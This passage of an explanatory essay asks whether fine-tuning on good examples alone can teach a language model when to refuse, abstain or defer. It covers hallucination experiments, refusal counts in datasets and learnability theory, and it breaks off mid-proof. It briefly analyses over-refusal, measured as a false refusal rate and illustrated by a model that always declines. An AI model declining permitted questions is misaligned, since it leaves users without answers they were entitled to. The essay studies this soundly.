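# Can a Model Learn When to Refuse or Abstain from Positive-Only Examples?

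## Declining, abstaining and deferring, and what "positive-only" can mean

A large language model gets most of what it knows from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but is an erratic assistant, so developers train it further on example prompts, each paired with a response worth imitating. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as often the first step in making a raw model well-behaved, followed by reinforcement learning.

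Most of the example responses are answers, such as a translation, a proof or a piece of code. But a good assistant sometimes withholds an answer, as when it declines to help with a burglary, admits that it doesn't recognise the title of a novel, or refers a question about medicines to a pharmacist. If a model can learn to do this from good examples alone, developers only need to collect good responses and train the model to copy them. Otherwise, someone also has to supply bad responses labelled as bad, or give feedback on the model's own responses.

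### What the training rewards

SFT adjusts the model's weights to make the example responses more probable. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, for one prompt *x* and its example response *y* as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the probability is what the model assigns to each response token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6.

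This sum has no separate term for wrong answers. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?", the example response is "Lima", and the model spreads its probability over just three responses: "Lima", "Cusco" and "I don't know". If "Lima" has probability 0.8, the loss is 0.22 whether the other 0.2 is on "Cusco" or on "I don't know". Raising the probability of "Lima" leaves less for the other two responses combined, but how that remainder is divided between them depends on pretraining and on how the model generalises.

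*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) shows this in a real model. Training Mistral-7B on 6,615 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. The correct answers seemed to become more likely, but not clearly more likely than the most likely wrong answer. Training that also used wrong answers, marked as wrong, separated the two more sharply.

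*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, arrives at the SFT objective by starting with responses that have positive or negative scores, discarding the negative ones, and setting every remaining score to one. This makes training more stable, because a method that lowers the probability of bad responses can keep lowering it indefinitely, but the model loses whatever it could have learned from the discarded responses. Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in where the responses come from. As *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) explains, in reinforcement learning the model generates the responses that are scored, whereas in SFT it only imitates someone else's.

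### Three ways to withhold an answer

To decline is to withhold the requested answer, in whatever words. The reasons for declining differ, and it helps to have a name for each:

- A refusal declines because the request should not be fulfilled. "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" calls for one.
- An abstention declines because the model does not know, or because the question has no answer as asked. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" calls for one, since no such novel exists.
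- A deferral passes the case to a person or system better placed to handle it. When a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot "Can I take this antibiotic with my heart pills?", the chatbot should hand the question to the pharmacist on duty.

When a model defers, someone else has to answer. In research on learning to defer, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, that is usually a human expert, whose performance the method models explicitly. Whether the chatbot should hand over the question about the antibiotic depends on how good both it and the pharmacist are. A doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant penalty.

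Papers use these words inconsistently. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, call all declining "abstention" and sort it by whether the reason lies in the query (which may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond anyone's knowledge), the model's knowledge, or human values. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, call all declining "refusal" and separate cases where the model cannot comply from cases where it should not. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reserves "refusal" for declining for safety and ethical reasons, which is close to the sense above.

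A reader can often judge from the prompt alone whether a request is harmful or a question is ambiguous, but whether a model knows the answer depends on the model. The right response to "Who won the 1931 Tour of Flanders?" may be a name from one model and "I don't know" from another, so a single dataset cannot be right for both. This problem is absent or much smaller for harmful requests, which is one reason to expect that refusal and abstention will not be equally easy to learn.

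Questions with a false premise are a borderline case. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, give the prompt "When did George Orwell write 'The Invisible Man'?" The good response is that Orwell didn't write it, and that H. G. Wells did and published it in 1897. This looks like a useful answer, but it doesn't give the date the user asked for, because Orwell never wrote the book. Jain and colleagues label it a refusal, von Recum and colleagues put invalid premises under "cannot", and Wen and colleagues count refuting the query among the standard ways to abstain. By the definitions above, it is an abstention. A dataset may therefore contain quite a few declines even if its makers believe it contains none.

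### Two kinds of positive-only data

"Positive-only" can describe two different kinds of dataset, both made up entirely of good completions. In answer-only data none of the completions decline, while in good-only data some do. The ten pairs below show the difference.

| Prompt | Completion | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima. | good answer |
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Jane Austen. | good answer |
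| What is 17 × 6? | 102. | good answer |
| Translate "good morning" into French. | Bonjour. | good answer |
| How do I plan a week's meals? | Start with the dinners, then… | good answer |
| How do I change the lock on my own door? | Unscrew the faceplate, then… | good answer |
| How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | I can't help with getting into someone else's home. | good refusal |
| Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | I don't know of a novel with that title. | good abstention |
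| Can I take this antibiotic with my heart pills? | I'm passing this to the pharmacist on duty. | good deferral |
| Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Elena Marsh, in 1987. | bad answer, marked as bad |

The first six pairs make an answer-only dataset, and the first nine make a good-only dataset. Going from six pairs to nine requires no new training method. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) formulates safety training this way, applying the usual SFT loss to the union of an ordinary instruction set and a set of toxic prompts with safe refusals. All ten pairs make a dataset with a negative example, which requires a training method that can use the mark, because plain SFT would teach the model to invent Elena Marsh.

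The burglar's question cannot appear in answer-only data, because the only good completion is one that declines. Such data therefore don't show whether a model should answer the question, which is different from showing that it should.

Real datasets can include examples that discourage abstention. Luo and colleagues show a training example in which a user asks whether Aquaria's "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala" are similar music "or not something you know?" The completion describes atmospheric and thematic similarities, though admitting ignorance would probably have been better. Their method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data ranked this example among those expected to weaken abstention. Because nobody had marked the example as bad, SFT trains the model to imitate it.

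### The act and the condition

A model that learns to decline must learn both the act (the wording, the tone, perhaps the offer of an alternative) and the condition (which prompts call for it). The main question is whether it can learn the condition from positive-only examples.

The nine good pairs show why. They fit the rule the makers intended, but they fit the rule "decline if the prompt mentions a neighbour, a pill or starlight" equally well. Both rules produce the same three declines in the same words. If somebody then asks how to invite a neighbour to dinner, only the second rule would lead to a decline.

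Von Recum and colleagues make the same distinction formally. They define one function that takes a prompt and a response and determines whether the response is a refusal, and another that takes only the prompt and estimates whether a refusal *should* occur. They study only the first, because the second involves ethical judgements that vary between cultures, legal systems and people. They also note that post-training teaches a model the second function implicitly. Nobody writes down the condition for refusing, so the model has to infer it from examples.

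One experiment suggests that a model can be made to decline more often without getting better at judging when it should. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built matched pairs of prompts for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film is meant. For each of the three kinds, they averaged the model's internal activations over 64 prompts that called for a decline and over their 64 partners, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding such a direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it decline more often, even on questions it should have answered. A direction computed from one kind of prompt also changed how often the model declined the other kinds.

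This result could mean that several separate conditions trigger a single shared act. But the direction comes from a contrast between prompts, so it may instead represent something like "there is a problem with this request". In that case, the intervention changes how the model interprets the prompt, and the decline follows from that interpretation. In both cases, the model can decline when declining isn't called for.

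### How many declines real datasets contain

Public datasets used for instruction tuning and for learning from human feedback contain few refusals, though nobody has an exact count. Von Recum and colleagues searched such datasets for examples similar to a seed set of refusals and had people label the results, 8,650 examples in all. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, supplied 4,894 of them, OpenOrca 1,315, Natural Instructions 1,182, ShareGPT 884, Alpaca 120, and Dolly, which has 15,000 examples, 27. These counts are about 0.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.2% of Dolly. They are lower bounds, since a similarity search misses refusals that don't resemble its seeds. Still, Jain and colleagues chose Alpaca for some of their experiments because it is largely free of refusals, and von Recum and colleagues note that some public datasets filter refusals out on purpose.

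Their taxonomy has 16 categories. The "should not" categories include illegal requests, privacy, hazardous information and explicit or offensive content. The "cannot" categories include missing skills, missing modalities (a text-only model can't draw), invalid premises and several kinds of missing information. The categories overlap, since a request to a text-only model for a graphic image falls under both "should not" and "cannot". When four people independently labelled 501 deliberately varied examples, all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases. One reason for the disagreement was that many refusals are a single short sentence with no explanation, which shows how to refuse but gives little indication of what called for the refusal.

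Newer open recipes add declines deliberately. The SFT mixture in *Tulu 3* (2024) takes about 12% of its prompts (110,983 of 939,344) from sets for safety and non-compliance. The mixture for the instruction-following models in *Olmo 3* (2025) takes about 5% (110,295 of 2,152,112) from its safety sets. Both figures overstate the share of declines, because some of these sets also contain harmless prompts with helpful answers, as *WildGuard* (2024) describes for its own training data.

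The Olmo 3 training mixture probably contains far more refusals than abstentions. About nine-tenths of its safety prompts come from two sets concerned mainly with harm. The remaining set, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 prompts, or 0.5% of the whole mixture, and covers incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests as well as unsafe ones. The tool-use data add some responses that decline because information or tools are missing, but *Olmo 3* doesn't give a count.

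### Measuring whether a model declines well

Three measures do most of the work:

- Abstention recall is the share of prompts calling for a decline on which the model does decline.
- The false refusal rate is the share of prompts calling for an answer on which the model declines.
- Coverage is the share of all prompts that the model answers.

Suppose a test has 200 prompts, of which 40 call for a decline and 160 for an answer.

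| Model | Abstention recall | False refusal rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always declines | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Declines on a coin toss (on average) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Declines on 30 of the 40 and 8 of the 160 | 75% | 5% | 81% |

A model that always declines has perfect recall but is useless, and it can still score well on plain accuracy. The CoCoNot evaluation, as Jain and colleagues use it, has 1,000 prompts that call for a decline and 379 that call for an answer, so a model that always declined would be right on 73% of them.

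The coin-tossing model refuses without having learned when to refuse. Its recall and false refusal rate are equal on average, whatever the odds of its coin. Evidence that a model has learned when to refuse must therefore come from the gap between the two rates, not from a rise in recall alone. None of the three measures covers calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

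Published recall figures are not always comparable because papers calculate recall differently. Luo and colleagues use the definition above, as do Itai and colleagues, following the benchmark AbstentionBench. Wen and colleagues also count every answerable question that the model got wrong as one on which it should have abstained. If the model gave wrong answers to 20 of the 152 correctly attempted questions in the table's last row, recall by their formula would fall from 75% to 50%.

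Researchers mostly use another language model to judge whether a response declines. Jain and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand on 150 responses and agreed with it on about 91%. Nearly all the disagreements were over hedged answers, which the judge had classed as answers but which count as refusals under the scoring rules.

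## The argument that imitating correct answers teaches guessing

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that SFT on correct answers can teach a model to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods as if it knew them. The technology news site The Decoder reported the talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. OpenAI (2022) had already made the core of the argument in its post introducing ChatGPT. One obstacle to accuracy, according to the post, is that supervised training misleads the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the human demonstrator knows. *TruthRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives much the same reason for expecting SFT to encourage hallucination.

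### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Whether a factual question calls for an answer or an abstention depends on what the model knows.
2. The annotator who writes the example responses doesn't know what the model knows.
3. Some of the correct answers in the data are therefore ones the model doesn't know, and SFT rewards the model for giving them anyway.
4. The model generalises from those examples, and what it picks up is a habit of answering without knowledge.
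5. When an annotator writes "I don't know", that tracks the annotator's ignorance and not the model's.
6. So imitation can teach a model how to abstain, but not when.

According to The Decoder, Schulman still wanted fine-tuning sets to include examples that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, since a model can learn those behaviours by copying. He looked to reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use them.

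The argument applies only to questions that the model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining. Goldberg separates these from tasks that supply a text to work from, such as summarising an article, and tasks that call for invention, such as writing a story. The argument also does not apply to most refusals, which rarely depend on what the model knows.

Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", which is too strong because it depends on two empirical questions, namely how a model generalises from answers it didn't know and how closely an annotator's ignorance matches the model's.

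### The film about Han Solo

Schulman's example is the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", with the response "Solo". He pictures a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads the graph and outputs text.

The first case is a model that learned about the film in pretraining and gives "Solo" a probability of 0.7. The loss on this example is 0.36, and training can lower it by making the model rely more on a connection it already has. That adjustment should also help with other questions whose answers are in the graph, so in this case SFT does what its users want.

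A model whose pretraining text contains nothing about the film might give "I don't know" a probability of 0.60, various invented titles a combined 0.39, and "Solo" 0.01. The loss is then 4.6. If each response counts as a single choice, one training step pushes up the score for "Solo" in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, compared with 0.3 for the model that knew the film. The step pushes the other scores down in proportion to their probabilities, 0.60 for "I don't know" and a combined 0.39 for the invented titles, so the honest response's score falls the most because that response was the most likely.

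Goldberg distinguishes two possible effects on other prompts. The model may memorise the pair, which does no harm but little good, since fine-tuning is meant to help with questions outside the training set too. Or it may generalise, and learn to produce something that looks like a title when asked about another unfamiliar film.

The annotator may not know the film either, which gives four cases:

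| | The model knows the film | The model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator knows it and writes "Solo" | trains recall | trains guessing |
| The annotator doesn't and writes "I don't know" | trains the model to withhold what it knows | trains abstention |

SFT teaches the right lesson where the annotator's knowledge happens to match the model's. As a workaround, Goldberg mentions training the model to say "I don't know" to a whole class of questions, such as those about people. But that only teaches it to avoid a topic, which is a weak substitute for detecting when it lacks knowledge.

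The annotator can also be another model. Developers often fine-tune a small model on responses from a stronger one, a practice called distillation, and Schulman predicted that this would make the small model hallucinate more. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the warning. Goldberg adds that the small model may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the stronger model could not answer them.

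### Acting on what only the demonstrator saw

The AI researcher Leo Gao had made a related argument in 2021, about imitation in general. A demonstrator often acts on information that the imitator lacks. Write *x* for what both can see, *h* for what only the demonstrator can see, and *a* for the action. An imitator that matches the demonstrations as well as it can will act with probabilities

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(a \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

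This is the same as drawing a guess about *h* and then acting as though one had observed it.

Suppose a clinic's receptionist checks a rota to answer "Is Dr Lee in today?" In the transcripts, the answer is "Yes, she is" 70% of the time and "No, not today" 30% of the time. A model trained on the transcripts without seeing the rota gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving the two answers in those proportions. If it moved half its probability to "I'd have to check", the loss would rise to 1.30, because the receptionist never needed to say that. The model that matches the proportions is perfectly calibrated, but every answer it gives sounds as if it had checked the rota.

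A model can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it will ask questions it doesn't need to ask. The two can differ in skill as well as knowledge. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is bad at it will use one just as rarely. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the output marks where the model guessed.

Gao's version doesn't need the fourth premise. Schulman and Goldberg assume that the model carries a bad habit from some questions to others. In Gao's version, the model does exactly what the loss rewards, on the same kind of question it trained on, so more data of the same sort wouldn't help.

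### What happens when the answers are new to the model

To test this, researchers first have to find out what a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did so for PaLM 2-M, a pretrained Google model, using EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from Wikidata. They asked the model each question under ten prompts, each showing four similar questions with their answers. Under each prompt they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question, and they sorted the questions by which of these answers were correct.

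| Category | What the model did before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | top answer right under every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | top answer right under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | top answer never right, some samples right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
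| Unknown | no answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The last row supports the third premise, because the model apparently lacked more than a third of the correct answers in a fairly ordinary question set. But the row also shows that the model was guessing before anyone fine-tuned it. When asked where Benedict is, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The prompts encouraged guessing, since all four worked examples gave an answer, but fine-tuning can hardly be the only cause.

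Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with their correct answers, varying how many came from each category. The test questions were about other people and places. The table gives test accuracy for training sets drawn from a single category, first at the epoch (pass through the data) with the best development score and then after 50 epochs, when the model had fitted every training example.

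| Training examples | Accuracy at the best epoch | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Training to the end on unknown facts left the model wrong on 44% of the questions it had answered reliably before. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best epoch, usually between the fifth and tenth, it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but after 50 epochs it prevented most of the damage.

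Across all the mixtures and epochs, a simple linear formula predicted accuracy quite well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has fitted so far, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. When half the training examples are known and half are unknown, fitting all the known ones adds about 3.7 points and fitting all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2.

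Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training. It dropped by up to 6 points on seven held-out relations, such as who founded a company or wrote a book, compared with up to 14 points on the relations used in training. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of generating answers without grounding them in its existing knowledge. It is hard to see why else learning a town's location would make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

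Still, this is indirect evidence for the fourth premise. The models in these experiments answered every question before and after training, so their willingness to answer couldn't rise. Instead, their accuracy fell on questions they had once got right. They may have started to guess where they used to recall, but they may also have forgotten the answers. The experiments also tested only one model on short questions, and the harm appeared mainly after more passes through the data than a careful developer would make. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) do report a similar problem in the broader setting of training models to follow instructions, where new knowledge or unfamiliar text in the training data can encourage hallucination.

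### Where the guesses come from

An experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, comes closer to the habit itself. Their hypothesis is that a model deals with the training examples it can't work out by learning one response, or one mix of responses, that does tolerably well on all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

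Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the example response to the *i*-th unfamiliar question, and *P* has to be the same for all unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess". Under SFT, it is the overall mix of responses to unfamiliar training questions. They predicted that the model would fall back on this mix for new unfamiliar questions.

They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.7, and they filled half of each training set with unfamiliar questions. In one version, the correct letters were spread evenly. In the other, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions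 and C for the other half, while the familiar questions still covered all four letters.

Both models were trained only on correct answers, and both favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% on each letter, and the second's towards 50% on B and 50% on C. The second model had learned how the answers to hard questions were distributed, which helps lower the loss. On questions it cannot answer, a model that splits its probability evenly between B and C has a loss of 0.69 per question, compared with 1.39 for one that spreads it evenly over all four letters.

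The other test used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They compared three training sets:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model answered familiar test questions mostly correctly and gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became unfamiliar.
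- With "I don't know" as the response to every unfamiliar question, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With equally many "I don't know" responses that weren't matched to the model's knowledge, it said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The third result is a small example of the argument's conclusion, since the model learned how to word an abstention and how often to abstain, but not when. A real annotator would probably do somewhat better, because facts that are obscure to people tend to be obscure to models too. So the fifth premise is safest as a claim that an annotator's "I don't know" tracks the model's ignorance *poorly*.

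Kang and colleagues also trained the model to state the premise of a book or film, using opening sentences from Wikipedia. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model made up a premise about a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. On average, 45% of the facts in its plot summaries were true, and 47% of those in its biographies. The researchers give no figure for the model before SFT, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the invention the training caused.

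This experiment bears more directly on the fourth premise than the PaLM experiment does, because it used questions the model couldn't answer in the first place and showed that the training responses control how the model responds to them. But the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show how far the habit would spread from trivia to, say, medical advice.

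### Looking inside the model first

The second premise describes how annotators usually work, but developers can do it differently. Both sets of experiments began by measuring which questions the model could answer correctly. Developers can then write "I don't know" as the answer to exactly the questions it can't, and train on those examples with ordinary SFT.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-and-half mixture, replacing the answers to the unknown questions. Their figures work out as follows for every 100 test questions at the best epoch:

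| Training responses to unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The number of wrong answers fell by more than half, while the number of right answers fell by about seven. Training for 50 epochs no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which stayed at 61.8%. The relabelled dataset contains only good examples, so the sixth step can't be a claim about imitation in general.

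The argument holds only for imitating someone who hasn't checked what the model knows. Checking takes a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort one set of questions, and the resulting labels apply only to that model. Long responses are even harder, because a good biography of a little-known person should include only the details the model knows. Kang and colleagues point out that such responses are costly to collect.

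### Teaching the fact instead of the habit

Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that training on "Solo" might just teach the model the film's name. One of them understood Schulman's talk to be about light fine-tuning that changes only the last few layers and leaves the stored facts alone. If training updates all the weights, it can add facts to the graph, much as pretraining does, and people don't usually say that pretraining teaches models to lie.

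Models can learn facts this way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, learned about 95% of the 8,000 new facts in its training set when all its weights were updated. But learning a fact helps only with questions about that fact. After 50 epochs of training on only unknown facts, PaLM 2-M correctly answered 3.2% of questions about other unknown facts. For the rest, training had given it only a way of responding.

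The comparison with pretraining doesn't support the objection much either. Most text comes from people who had information the model lacks, so by Gao's reasoning a pretrained model should also fill gaps with confident guesses, as PaLM 2-M did with Benedict.

### The InstructGPT figures

Another reader pointed to OpenAI's own results with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Schulman helped develop InstructGPT, which was trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chart in the InstructGPT paper appeared to show that the SFT models hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and those that had also gone through reinforcement learning. If SFT teaches guessing, the SFT models should have hallucinated more.

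A third reader replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that SFT beat reinforcement learning only for the largest, with 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. A better reply is that the chart counts hallucinations on closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the model adds something that isn't in the supplied text. Goldberg sets those tasks aside. A model can become more faithful to a supplied article while becoming more likely to invent film titles, so the chart is not evidence for or against the argument.

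Later evidence on factual questions is mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) uses the question sets SimpleQA and TriviaQA to compare models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning became more accurate. Models distilled by SFT alone became less reliable, as Schulman had predicted. But models trained by reinforcement learning without SFT also became less reliable, which the argument gives no reason to expect. The models also differ in many ways besides the order of their training.

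### Forgetting instead of guessing

Kaplan and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty, because it concerns the argument's main experimental support. They repeated the PaLM experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked accuracy on other facts the models had known well. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

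They considered three explanations. The model might have learned a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman thought. It might have run out of room to store facts. Or the new facts might have interfered with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To tell these apart, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model didn't know either kind beforehand and learned both completely. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names looked real. With identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points at any scale. A general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy equally in both cases, so the difference counts against that explanation. It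 also counts against a shortage of room, since a million facts take up space whatever the places are called.

Mixing identifier pieces into the names gave intermediate results. The table covers 10,000 invented places. Similarity is the average cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
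|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject, *k*, to an output direction for each answer, *u*. One training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* to an old question by roughly

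$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly. The identifier pushes just as hard in the same direction, but hardly overlaps with Milan.

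They also prevented most of the loss while still teaching the new facts. Their method adds a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model that had trained only on known facts. This cut the fall from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the same penalty reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7.

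Much of what the PaLM experiment measured was therefore probably forgetting. That makes it weaker evidence for the fourth premise, but doesn't refute the premise. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, so they don't measure what the model does with questions it could never answer. The random identifiers are also an odd test of a guessing habit, since a model could learn to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still not guess about names.

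The TriviaQA result is harder to explain by interference. The questions stayed the same and only the responses to unfamiliar ones changed, from correct answers to "I don't know". The model's behaviour changed too on new unfamiliar questions, for which it had no stored answers to lose. However, Llama 2 7B started as a pretrained model that hadn't been taught to abstain. Training it on correct answers left it guessing, but this doesn't show that such training would stop a model from abstaining if it already did.

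## Learning a boundary from examples on one side of it

Answer-only data contain only prompts that a model should answer, so the model would have to learn when to decline without seeing any prompt it should decline. Good-only data contain both kinds of prompt, and each prompt is labelled by whether its completion answers or declines, so learning when to decline becomes ordinary two-class classification. But good-only data contain no wrong completions, so the model would still have to learn the boundary between true and false statements from true ones alone.

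Theorists have studied one-sided learning since the 1960s, and they know fairly exactly when it is possible.

### Guesses that no example can correct

E. Mark Gold set out the basic model in 1967. A "language" is a set of strings, such as all true statements or all questions that a model should answer. An adversary picks a language *K* from a list of candidates that the learner knows, then reveals the members of *K* one at a time. The adversary chooses the order but must eventually reveal every member. After each example, the learner guesses which candidate is *K*. It never sees a string from outside *K* and gets no feedback on its guesses. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if all its guesses are right from some point on. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares the learner to a child, who hears plenty of valid sentences and few examples of invalid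 ones.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses this collection of candidates: the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Suppose *K* is the multiples of 4 and the examples so far are 12, 8 and 20. The 8 rules out a guess of "multiples of 3", but no example will ever rule out "even numbers", because every multiple of 4 is even. Examples can correct a guess that leaves out part of *K*, but not one that covers all of *K* and more.

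With this collection, the learner can avoid the trap by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. After seeing 12 it guesses the multiples of 12, after seeing 8 it switches to the multiples of 4, and it never has to change again. This works because the learner starts with a narrow guess and widens it only when a new example doesn't fit.

A learner can't always start with a narrow guess. Suppose a model will face an endless series of questions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It should answer either all of them or all but one, and its training data contain only questions it should answer. If the learner guesses "answer them all" and question 5 is the exception, no example will show that the guess is wrong. It could instead guess that the exception is the lowest-numbered question it hasn't seen. That works if there is an exception, but if there isn't, the guess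 is wrong at every step.

No cleverer method works either. An adversary can hold back question 1 and show questions 2, 3, 4 and so on until the learner guesses "all but 1". The learner must eventually guess this, because it would be the right answer if question 1 never appeared. The adversary then shows question 1, holds back the lowest question not yet shown, and shows later ones until the learner names the held-back question as the exception. If this goes on forever, every question appears, so the right answer was "answer them all", yet the learner has named an exception infinitely many times. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a similar argument using arithmetic progressions.

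In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Each candidate *L* must have a finite set of its own members, called a tell-tale, such that no other candidate containing the tell-tale is a proper subset of *L*. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) describes the tell-tale as a finite fingerprint. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is enough, because any candidate that contains 6 contains all its multiples. "Answer them all" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of questions also fits "all but *n*" for some question *n* outside the set.

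Many simple collections fail the condition, including the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

### Detecting errors from correct statements

Karbasi and colleagues apply this theory to hallucination. They let *K* be the set of correct statements and *G* the set of statements that a language model produces. A detector is given examples from *K* and can check whether any given statement is in *G*. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all of *G* lies inside *K*. They prove that this is possible exactly when *K* can be identified in the limit.

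One half of the proof assumes a learner that can identify *K*. The detector runs this learner and compares *G* with the learner's current guess, checking one more statement at each step. Once the guess has settled on *K*, the detector will eventually find any false statement in *G*.

The other half turns a working detector into a learner that identifies *K*:

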